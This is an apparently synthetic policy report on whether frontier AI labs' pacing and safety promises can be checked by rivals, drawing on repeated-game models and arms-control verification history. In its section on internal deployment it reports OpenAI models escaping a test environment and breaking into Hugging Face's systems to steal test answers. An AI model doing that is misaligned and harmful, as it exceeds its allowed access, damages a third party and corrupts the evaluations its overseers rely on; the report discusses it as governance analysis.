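# Which AI safety promises between rival companies can be checked from outside

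## The promises AI companies are discussing and what it means to check them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In 2026 the group includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which compete for customers, investors and researchers. In the second half of the year, several of their leaders argued publicly that AI models were improving faster than the work on their safety, and that no company could realistically slow down alone. They adopted the word "pacing" for deliberately choosing how fast the most capable AI advances. By December 2026 these discussions had led to an employee petition, two essays by the head of Anthropic and a memo by the heads of OpenAI. None of these is a binding agreement between companies.

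Such an agreement would be hard to keep, because a company that holds back while its rivals don't loses business to them. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. One company's caution therefore depends on how cautious it believes its rivals are. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the company makes major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

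### From a petition to draft rules

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that 1,386 people have signed. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had spoken to wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, rather than to pause.

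The petition's signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Their involvement makes the petition weaker evidence of a staff revolt and somewhat better evidence that the companies' leaders would accept tools of this kind.

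On 4 September, the politicians who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. Their statement is on the New York State Assembly website (2026).

Amodei set out a plan the same month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside assessors lasting access close to an employee's, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei calls this the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable.
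- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He concedes that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators on its own, and a voluntary White House accord has since encouraged the industry to do something similar.

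On 30 November came a sequel. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offered "an early outline" of legislation with five principles. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe what each would require:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks of a new frontier model when it starts to train the model and when it starts to use it internally, as well as at public release. It would also disclose serious incidents.
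2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. Authorities could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to society were unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The voluntary step from September would become a legal duty.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement**, the process in which AI systems design and train their own successors without human involvement. After a large jump in capability, a company would wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. A regulator could extend the wait.
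5. **Pacing.** Authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model whose safety and security fell short of the standard for its level of ability.

Altman and Brockman's memo, published the same day, starts from a different worry. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They want limits on how far AI may exceed people, which society could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They also want developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company must add protections or stop. They suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the main yardstick. They think the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, roughly how well people can follow what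 a model is doing. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot".

People use "pacing" to mean different things. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use it to mean controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed, within a country or internationally. Observer's opinion piece *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues for pacing only release. Laboratories would carry on as before, as drug companies do, but their models would be tested before reaching the market. A company could follow every release rule while breaking every development rule by building a very capable model and not selling it.

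Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to implement it. That seems a little strong, since Amodei's second essay gives a number of days, but the complaint still holds for capability thresholds. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, points out in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that Amodei concedes the necessary capability measures are still in development. Until they exist, Desai says, nobody can enforce a block on models above a threshold.

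### Eight candidate provisions

A provision is one specific promise within an agreement. The proposals of 2026, together with Anthropic's own voluntary steps, suggest eight kinds.

| Provision | What a company would promise | Where it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | To use no more than a set amount of training compute on a model, counted in FLOP (arithmetic operations) | One way to put a number on the limits to progress in Amodei's "democratic coordination" |
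| Limit on training runs | To start a large run only after a set date or a risk assessment | Amodei's principles on risk assessment and on testing |
| Release timing | To keep a finished model from customers for a set time, or until testers have finished | The case in Observer for pacing release |
| Capability threshold | To add safeguards or stop when a model reaches a stated level of ability | The OpenAI memo; Amodei's pacing principle |
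| Safeguard quality | To keep protections against misuse, such as refusal training, filters and account checks, at an agreed strength | The "sufficient safeguards" in the OpenAI memo |
| Weight security | To protect the numbers that make up a trained model against theft | One of Anthropic's reasons for postponing its next training run, as InfoCom reports |
| Safety staffing | To put an agreed number of people on safety work | Anthropic's transfer of technical staff to safety work, which Mynavi News describes |
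| Research plans | To stay out of a line of research, or to delay it | Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait |

Real agreements would probably combine several of these, and a combination can be harder to check than its parts. To check compliance with OpenAI's proposal that a developer must show sufficient safeguards before passing a threshold, a rival would have to know how capable the model is, what protections surround it and whether they are sufficient. The last is a matter of opinion, and Altman and Brockman accept that interpreting such standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". Two honest companies could look at the same facts and disagree about whether a breach had occurred.

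Exceptions cause a similar problem. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of Amodei's waiting period. Mynavi News reports that during those days the company will still use the new model for security and safety research, once it has judged internal use safe. The exception is sensible, but anyone checking the promise would have to tell safety research apart from research that makes the next model stronger, and one experiment can easily serve both purposes.

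### How a company makes a model, and what shows outside

**Chips.** A frontier developer buys or rents a very large number of specialised processors and runs them in data centres. This stage leaves many traces, because data centres need land, permits, cooling equipment and grid connections, and chip suppliers report their sales to investors. Outsiders can learn something from this evidence about how much computing a company could do, but much less about what the company uses that computing for.

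**Pretraining.** The model then processes a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model weights, the numbers that make up the model. A large run can use thousands of chips for weeks or months. The main sign from outside is heavy electricity use, but a data centre that answers customers' questions also uses a lot of electricity, and the building looks the same.

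**Post-training.** A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, engineers reward it for good answers and for completing practice tasks, and they train it to refuse dangerous requests. They can do this in many rounds, and they can return to the same pretrained model months later to make another product. Outsiders can see very little of this work while it is under way, but they can observe its effects in the model's behavior once customers can use it.

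**Internal deployment.** A company can use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, and outsiders normally see none of this use. Staff use the model to write code and run experiments, including those for the next model, which is why Amodei's waiting period applies at this stage.

Outsiders did learn of one such model in July 2026, after it took part in a break-in. Nolan reports that two OpenAI models, one of them a more capable system that OpenAI had not released, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI then said the unreleased model was an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never meant to sell. If the test environment had held, OpenAI's rivals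 would probably have had no reason to ask about that model.

**Release.** Most frontier developers sell access through an API, a paid interface through which customers send queries to a model that stays on the developer's machines. The release date is public, and so are the prices. Developers usually publish a system card too, a document about the model's tests and risks. Anyone with an account can question the model at length, though customers see only its answers and never the weights. (Some companies publish the weights as well, and then outsiders can examine the model itself.)

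Even public events are little help in checking a promise that nobody has written down. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing frontier models after Amodei's September essay, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. According to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), both companies said they meant to slow this work, not stop it. The releases were public, but nobody could tell whether they broke a promise because no provision set how many releases, or how soon, would be too many.

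### What a rival can see, and the four grades

In this report, a rival is a competing company that has only public information and an ordinary customer account. It can read system cards, company filings and job advertisements, buy satellite images and pay for as many queries as it likes. It cannot enter the other company's offices, read its code or interview its staff. It may learn more from leaks or from researchers who change employers, but it can hardly sign an agreement expecting to detect violations that way.

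From this position a provision can fall into one of four grades.

**Visible** means that anyone can see compliance or breach without the company's help. A shop's promise to open on Sundays is of this kind.

**Estimable** means that outsiders can infer compliance from indirect signs, with a stated margin of error. For example, analysts estimate how much oil a country exports by counting tankers and judging how low they sit in the water. If outsiders can measure something only to within a factor of two, they can't tell when a company exceeds its limit by a fifth.

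A promise is **checkable with access** if only someone the company lets in can check whether it is being kept, as a health inspector does in a restaurant kitchen. The rival then relies on the inspector's competence and independence, and on how much access the company actually gave.

A promise is **not checkable** if no outsider, even one with access, can confirm with useful confidence that it was kept. An example is a manager's promise to give an idea serious thought, because the manager can produce minutes of a meeting whether or not anyone thought seriously about the idea.

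A promise's grade depends more on its wording than on its subject. It takes an inspector to check a restaurant's promise to keep its kitchen clean, but any passer-by can check a promise to post the latest inspection score in the window. The second promise doesn't commit the restaurant to a clean kitchen, though, and a rule that anyone can check may do little good. A provision also doesn't get a better grade because no violations have come to light. The Hugging Face intrusion exposed a hidden model by accident, but a year without such accidents would not show that no hidden models exist.

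A company may also notice a breach without being able to prove it. Suppose its engineers see power use jump at a competitor's data centre two months before the agreed start date for a training run. They may be fairly sure that the competitor has started early, and that may be enough for their managers to bring forward their own run. The jump in power use would not convince a court, because the competitor could say it was serving more customers, and only its internal records would settle the matter. The public would also have reason to doubt the accusation, since the accuser gains if the competitor looks dishonest.

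How much proof an agreement needs depends on who enforces it. Under Amodei's legislative outline, a public authority could block a model but would have to follow clear procedures, which implies that it would need evidence others can examine. Companies that have only given each other their word may have no court to go to. Competition law usually forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less or to produce it later. Critics have noticed this, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* attacks the whole plan as good for established companies at the expense of newcomers.

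Even with legislation, outsiders may have little proof that a company is keeping its promises. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a mandatory risk assessment that a determined company would find hard to game. He thinks that if a company ignores the spirit of the exercise, outsiders can do no more than notice. When rivals make a promise with no regulator to enforce it, they may have to rely on noticing violations, and whether that is enough depends on how the other companies respond.

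## When a promise between rivals holds: the theory of monitoring

To work out whether rivals will keep a promise that no court enforces, economists normally treat it as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice again and again and can respond to what happened before. The classic example is a price-fixing cartel. Each member could earn more by secretly undercutting the others, and the cartel survives only while its members expect the resulting price war to cost them more than the extra sales bring in. Two AI companies that agree on a safety limit are in much the same position.

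### The game with two companies

Suppose two frontier developers have agreed on a limit, and each month, each one either keeps it or breaks it. A company earns R in a month when both keep the limit, P when both break it, and T when it breaks the limit while the other keeps it. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P, so the companies would rather both keep the limit than both break it, but each would do better still by breaking it alone. These payoffs can include anything a company cares about, such as safety.

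Let d be the weight a company gives a payoff next month relative to the same payoff today. At d = 0.9, a payoff next month counts for 90% of its value today, and one in two months for 81%. Let p be the chance per month that the rival notices a breach. Both companies keep to the limit until one notices a breach, and from the next month on they race permanently.

A company that breaks the limit once gains T − R immediately. With probability p its rival notices, and the company then earns P instead of R in every later month. The weights of those later months, d + d² + d³ and so on, add up to d / (1 − d), so exposure costs (R − P) × d / (1 − d). The promise holds if the expected cost is at least as large as the gain:

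p × (R − P) × d / (1 − d) ≥ T − R

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives the usual form:

**p × d × (R − P) ≥ (1 − d) × (T − R)**

A company whose breach goes undetected faces the same choice again the next month, so if a single breach isn't in its interest, repeated breaches aren't either.

Suppose a company gains 2 by breaking the promise for a month (T − R = 2) and loses 1 in each later month if its rival notices (R − P = 1). At d = 0.9 the later months have a total weight of 9, so a company that is caught loses 9, and a 2 in 9 chance of the rival noticing, about 22% a month, is enough to deter a breach. At d = 0.8 the later months have a total weight of only 4, so the chance has to reach 50%. At d = 2/3 the rival would have to notice every breach, and below that no amount of monitoring can make the promise hold.

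Even when the condition is met, the companies may still race. If each expects the other to cheat, neither gains by being the only one to keep the limit, so racing from the start is stable too. The formula also leaves out what an honest company loses while its rival cheats unnoticed, and a company that fears this loss may never sign.

### What a lead is worth, and how long the race lasts

T − R is roughly the value of a head start, and there is little evidence of its size. According to a critical post on techtrenches.dev, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The post also reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7%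 on the morning its six-week postponement of a training run made headlines, though an index provider was adding the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors think six weeks are worth.

If a lead is worth twice as much, so that T − R = 4, the required chance of detection also doubles, to 44% at d = 0.9 and 100% at d = 0.8.

The weight d also depends on how likely the rivalry is to last another month. If a company is patient enough that d = 0.95, its promise holds with a detection chance of only 11%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance each month that someone wins the race outright, after which the rivals have nothing left to withhold from each other. The effective weight then falls to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the necessary detection chance rises to 34%.

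Both problems would get worse if AI systems did much of the work of building their successors, because a lead of a few months would then compound and the race could end sooner. Amodei wants his 60-to-90-day wait for this stage, but by this arithmetic, that is also when rivals would find a purely voluntary wait hardest to sustain.

A larger R − P lowers the detection chance needed. A company that thinks racing is very dangerous expects to lose a lot if restraint collapses, so its R − P is large. If R − P is 3 instead of 1, a detection chance of about 7% is enough at d = 0.9. Companies that believe their own warnings should therefore need less monitoring than companies that don't.

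A company that punishes a breach by racing does what the agreement was supposed to prevent and adds to the danger that made it sign. A rival who guesses that the company will hold back has little to fear. Racing for a limited time would be a milder threat, and in the example, six months of it is enough to deter a breach with a 50% chance of detection and d = 0.9.

Staff and customers can also punish a company. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them, and says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He has an interest in this account, but recruitment could plausibly put pressure on companies where researchers are scarce. That pressure would shrink T − R for any breach that became public.

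### Late notice and false alarms

Suppose the rival always notices a breach, but only after a delay. In the example with d = 0.9, the promise holds if the company that breaks it has an advantage for three months before the rival reacts, but not if it has one for four. At d = 0.8, the promise holds only if the advantage lasts no more than one month. Checks at random times deter somewhat better than checks on a fixed schedule with the same average delay, because a company that breaks the promise may be caught immediately.

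False alarms are harder to deal with. A rival may mistake an ordinary rise in power use for a forbidden training run. If the chance of this is 5% each month, and an alarm ends the agreement, two honest companies will end up racing after 20 months on average.

False alarms also weaken deterrence while the agreement lasts. A company that may lose the agreement anyway has less to protect, and only the *extra* chance of an alarm counts against cheating. With f as the monthly chance of a false alarm and p as the chance of an alarm in a month with a breach, the condition becomes:

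(p − f) × d × (R − P) ≥ (1 − d × (1 − f)) × (T − R)

Here is the chance of an alarm that a breach must carry for the promise to hold, with R − P = 1 throughout:

| Weight on the next month (d) | T − R = 2 | T − R = 4 | T − R = 2, with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 11% | 21% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 22% | 44% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 100% | 65% |
| 0.7 | 86% | impossible | impossible |

At d = 0.9, the false alarms also reduce what the agreement is worth to each company, compared with racing, by almost a third.

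False accusations are more likely to end an agreement with more members. If five companies sign and each has a separate 5% risk of being falsely accused each month, there will be at least one false accusation in 23% of months, and the agreement will last a little over four months on average. Companies could ask for an explanation or wait for a second sign before reacting, but a cheat would use the extra time. A more sensitive alarm catches more breaches but also accuses more honest companies. Only better evidence improves detection and reduces false accusations at the same time.

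### Evidence that convinces a rival but not a court

Economists who study contracts call a fact *observable* if the parties to an agreement can see it, and *verifiable* if they can also prove it to an outsider who can enforce the agreement, usually a judge. If a competitor's engineers infer an early training run from power use, the run is observable but not verifiable.

The p in the formula needs only observable breaches, so an informal pact can draw on evidence that would be useless to a regulator.

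For the promise to hold, both companies must be able to see the same evidence of a breach. Suppose OpenAI alone sees a suspicious sign at Anthropic and begins to race in response. If Anthropic has been honest, it sees only that OpenAI has broken the agreement. Each company believes that the other cheated, and neither can prove the other wrong. Companies could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand which signs count as a breach, or by relying on one assessor who reports the same findings to everyone.

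### Can rivals know too much about each other?

In the repeated game, a company keeps its promise because its rival can see what it does. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI and found that knowing about rivals can make it more dangerous.

Each team in their model has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety s, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 in a disaster. They call e "enmity", and at e = 1 a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability decides the race, so a team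 gains little by choosing less safety.

They then worked out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone, for three states of knowledge. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the results are:

| What the teams know | The winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability, not even their own | Full | 0% |
| Only their own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
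| Everyone's capability | Equal to its lead over the other team, up to full | 42% |

When teams know everything, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. If it took more, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. The leader takes every precaution when its lead is large, and very few when a rival is close.

Private knowledge can be more dangerous than public knowledge. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% when teams know nothing, 78% when they know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's. (The paper's printed formula for the private case contains an error, so the 78% comes from the safety rule that precedes it.) Ignorance is safest in every version, but it is hardly possible in 2026, when companies publish their test scores and sell access to their models.

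The model differs greatly from a pact between companies. Its teams choose once, make no promises, and learn about each other's capability, not compliance. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to move away from the dangerous equilibrium, but note that secrecy makes such agreements harder to reach. The result is therefore a reason to care about what else a check reveals, not a reason to avoid monitoring. For example, proof that a company kept to a compute cap could also show its rivals how close they are to catching up.

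In an ideal verification scheme, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, one party could confirm that another is following the rules while the most important secrets of both stay secure. The Initiative points out that companies bound by rules want their rivals bound too, so such a scheme is very valuable to them.

Information can also speed up a race by helping rivals go faster. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR published an assessment, based on internal data, of how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument is reasonable,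 though a company that simply wanted to keep a trade secret would make the same one.

### Promises that depend on a rival's conduct

Some companies already make their own safety rules depend on what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, that allows it to adjust those rules if a rival releases a high-risk system without "comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

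This clause would probably deter very little, although it looks like the threat in the repeated game. If OpenAI relaxed a safeguard, the rival would face a somewhat stronger competitor, while most of the added risk would fall on the public. The clause does more to protect OpenAI from being the only careful company. Its trigger is also only partly observable. Everyone can see a release, but whether a system is high-risk and whether its safeguards are comparable are matters of judgement, and a model that a rival uses only internally would not trigger the clause. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge an adjustment publicly is more useful to rivals, because they would not have to detect the change themselves.

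In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause that had been in its earlier policy, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Semafor reports that it did so partly because, in one executive's view, unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, argues that if a careful developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An appendix contains the commitments that replaced the pause.

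Anthropic's main commitments concern "highly capable" models, those it concludes have crossed its threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for AI to help double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay ends early if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its protections at least match theirs. Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to adopt a competitor's better safety measure when the cost is comparable, though this doesn't necessarily involve a delay.

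The question may already matter in practice. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic believed that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, and it was still evaluating what the determination implied. The call was close even with internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. To apply its appendix, Anthropic has to make the same kind of judgement about competitors whose internal data it has never seen, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario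 applies.

The appendix differs most from the repeated game when evidence is missing. In the repeated game, companies keep the limit until they notice a breach. In the appendix, Anthropic promises a delay only once it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or that they are careful. Without that evidence it has promised no delay, so missing evidence has the same effect as a false alarm. Showing that *every* relevant competitor is careful also becomes harder as their number grows. If there were four, and Anthropic had an independent 90% chance of establishing each one's good conduct, it would have only a 66% chance of establishing it for all four.

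The post on techtrenches.dev says an earlier conditional pledge by Anthropic "never has to be kept", because some rival will always refuse. That criticism is too strong for the present policy, which would require Anthropic to delay if it had a significant lead, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. But Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant, so rivals couldn't easily show that it had broken the promise.

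Rivals also have reasons to mislead Anthropic. A competitor that is catching up gains if Anthropic still believes it is ahead, because Anthropic then continues to delay. A competitor with weak protections gains by making them look strong, because Anthropic would then have to wait until it had matched them. Anthropic presumably knows this, so it has reason to discount what rivals tell it about themselves unless it can check.

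## What arms control shows about choosing rules that can be checked

Like Anthropic and its competitors, governments that distrust each other can't rely on what the other side tells them, but they have still made agreements. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Some let foreign inspectors into missile bases, and others rely entirely on each government's word.

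### How treaties check compliance

**National technical means** are a state's own tools for watching another state from outside, such as satellites, radar and listening posts. The US and the Soviet Union relied on them alone to verify SALT I, the 1972 accord that capped their launchers for long-range missiles. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them.

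**Data exchange and notifications** are reports that the parties make about themselves. Under New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the US and Russia exchanged figures on their forces twice a year. They also notified each other of events such as a new missile leaving its factory.

**On-site inspections** check those reports. New START allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year at short notice, and inspectors could pick a missile and count the warheads on it. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. According to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023. New START expired on 5 February 2026.

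**Permanent monitors** stay at one site. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, including the Soviet SS-20. But a Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, with the same first stage. American inspectors watched the factory gate for 13 years and X-rayed containers that could hold an SS-20. The scanner measured the second stage, where the two missiles differed, so the inspectors could tell the missiles apart without opening the container and studying the SS-25. In return, Soviet inspectors watched a rocket plant in Utah.

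A treaty can also have no verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits germ weapons but provides for no inspections. It allows work on the same germs for peaceful and protective purposes, so a laboratory's equipment doesn't show whether it is complying. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built an enormous secret weapons programme, partly inside an organisation that posed as a civilian drug producer. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

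### Limiting what the other side can count

In 1964 the US proposed a freeze on missile numbers, with inspectors to check it. The Soviets refused the inspectors, and American officials privately decided that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. By 1972 satellites could reliably photograph missile silos, though not the missiles inside. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is why SALT I succeeded where the freeze had failed. The negotiators dropped the inspectors and limited launchers instead of missiles.

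A launcher is a proxy, something countable that a rule limits in place of the thing that matters, which here was how much of the other country each side could destroy. That depended on warheads. Both governments then fitted their missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads while their launchers stayed within the limits.

New START came closer to what mattered by limiting warheads, but it counted each bomber as one warhead however many weapons the bomber could carry. It also left out short-range nuclear weapons and some of Russia's newer designs. According to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, some experts wanted only a short extension in 2021, conditional on talks about these weapons. The Biden administration extended the treaty for the full five years without conditions.

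For AI, the natural proxy is training compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives several reasons. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, and the hardware takes up space and power that others can notice. Chips are easy to measure and, unlike data and algorithms, can't be copied for free. Few companies own many of them, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. The report also finds that current techniques can't reliably verify a model's inner workings.

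SALT I capped missile launchers, but designers fit more warheads onto each one. A compute cap would probably have the same weakness, because engineers can use better data and methods to get more ability out of the same number of operations. Companies might even put more effort into this than before, since they could no longer add compute beyond the cap.

### The overweight cruiser

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited cruisers to 10,000 long tons and 8-inch guns. Italy signed, but its naval command couldn't get the armour and speed it wanted within that weight, so it let its designers exceed the limit. The *Gorizia*, one of four ships in the resulting class, entered service in December 1931. She weighed about 11,700 tons, 17% over the limit.

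In August 1936 her aviation fuel exploded near Tangier, and she went to Gibraltar for repairs. British officials examined her in dry dock and concluded that she was well over the limit. The main facts hold up, although accounts differ on whether she had been on station off Spain or was returning from a visit to Germany. Britain made no formal complaint. According to the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, dockyard staff reported the finding to their superiors, but the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, never raised it with Rome.

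By then the breach had lasted 56 months, and the treaty had about four months left. Britain found the breach by luck, just as Hugging Face was lucky to catch OpenAI's unreleased model in its systems.

The Admiralty had knowingly accepted this risk. It advised the Cabinet in 1932 that nobody needed inspectors to count ships or check gun sizes, and that other countries would soon notice a large excess in tonnage. Spies might miss a small excess, but it would matter little. Battleships were relatively easy to check because they took years to build in open shipyards.

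### Catching a breach before it matters

American officials in the 1970s called verification *adequate* if they would detect any violation large enough to matter, early enough to respond before the violator gained from it. An illegal battleship took years to build, so a rival that found out after six months could still build its own. By this standard, the failure to stop the *Gorizia* was probably tolerable. In March 1941 the British fleet sank the other three ships of her class in one night, despite their extra armour.

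AI companies would have much less time. If a company broke Amodei's proposed waiting period and used a new model to build the next one, it would benefit from the first day, and the wait would be over within 60 to 90 days. A rival who found out after four months would be too late to prevent the head start. Four months was also the point at which cheating became worthwhile in the earlier example with d = 0.9.

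The size of the permitted amount matters too. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden weapon changes little in the first case and a great deal in the second. Similarly, if several companies may train models up to a generous cap, one that exceeds it by a tenth gains a small advantage. If all of them have stopped, a single secret run could give the cheat the only model of its kind. A full pause would therefore need closer monitoring than a cap. (A ban does have one advantage, which is that a single sighting proves a breach.)

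Detecting a violation in time does not help if nobody acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The end of the INF Treaty fits this argument fairly well. In 2014 the US publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019. AI companies may have the opposite weakness. A company that already wants to go faster gains an excuse when it finds that a rival has broken a promise, so it might respond to rather thin evidence.

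### Why an honest government may refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman argue that a government can relieve its rival's fear of secret cheating by letting the rival inspect it, so this fear alone does not explain why arms control is rare. To explain why governments refuse inspection, they use a model in which one state may arm and another may monitor it.

Suppose two states divide something worth 10. In an arms race, the stronger state gets 6, the weaker gets 3, and the race wastes the remaining 1. Under a deal, the stronger state can give the saved 1 to the weaker state, which then has 4 as long as it builds no new weapon. With the weapon, the weaker state could demand 9. It can secretly try to build one in any period, and each attempt uses up 0.1 and has a 10% chance of success. If an attempt fails and the other side notices, the deal collapses and the weaker state is back to 3.

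Let t be the chance that the other side notices a failed attempt, and let d, the weight on the next period, be 0.9 again. Staying honest is then worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. A secret attempt is worth 3.95 − 0.81t, so the weaker state stays honest if t is at least 43%. The general condition is

**d × [q + t × (1 − q)] × S ≥ d × q × G − k**

where q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, S is what the deal saves (1), G is the value of having the weapon over being caught (9 − 3 = 6), and k is the cost of trying. If satellites and spies provide a high enough t, the states need no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

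If satellites and spies aren't enough, the weaker state has to let inspectors in, and they will see more than the weapon they are looking for. The weaker state can always expel them and start to arm, which is worth about 3.5 to it here, so a deal can leave the stronger state at most 6.5. If the inspectors learn enough about air defences or bases to make an attack worth more than 6.5 to the stronger state, it will prefer to attack. The weaker state expects this and refuses the inspections, even if it has nothing to hide. The security requirement is that inspections must not reveal that much, and a deal is possible only if some level of inspection meets both requirements.

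In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspectors could learn *only* whether the other side was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. They therefore think the main obstacle to a deal is what else the inspectors might learn.

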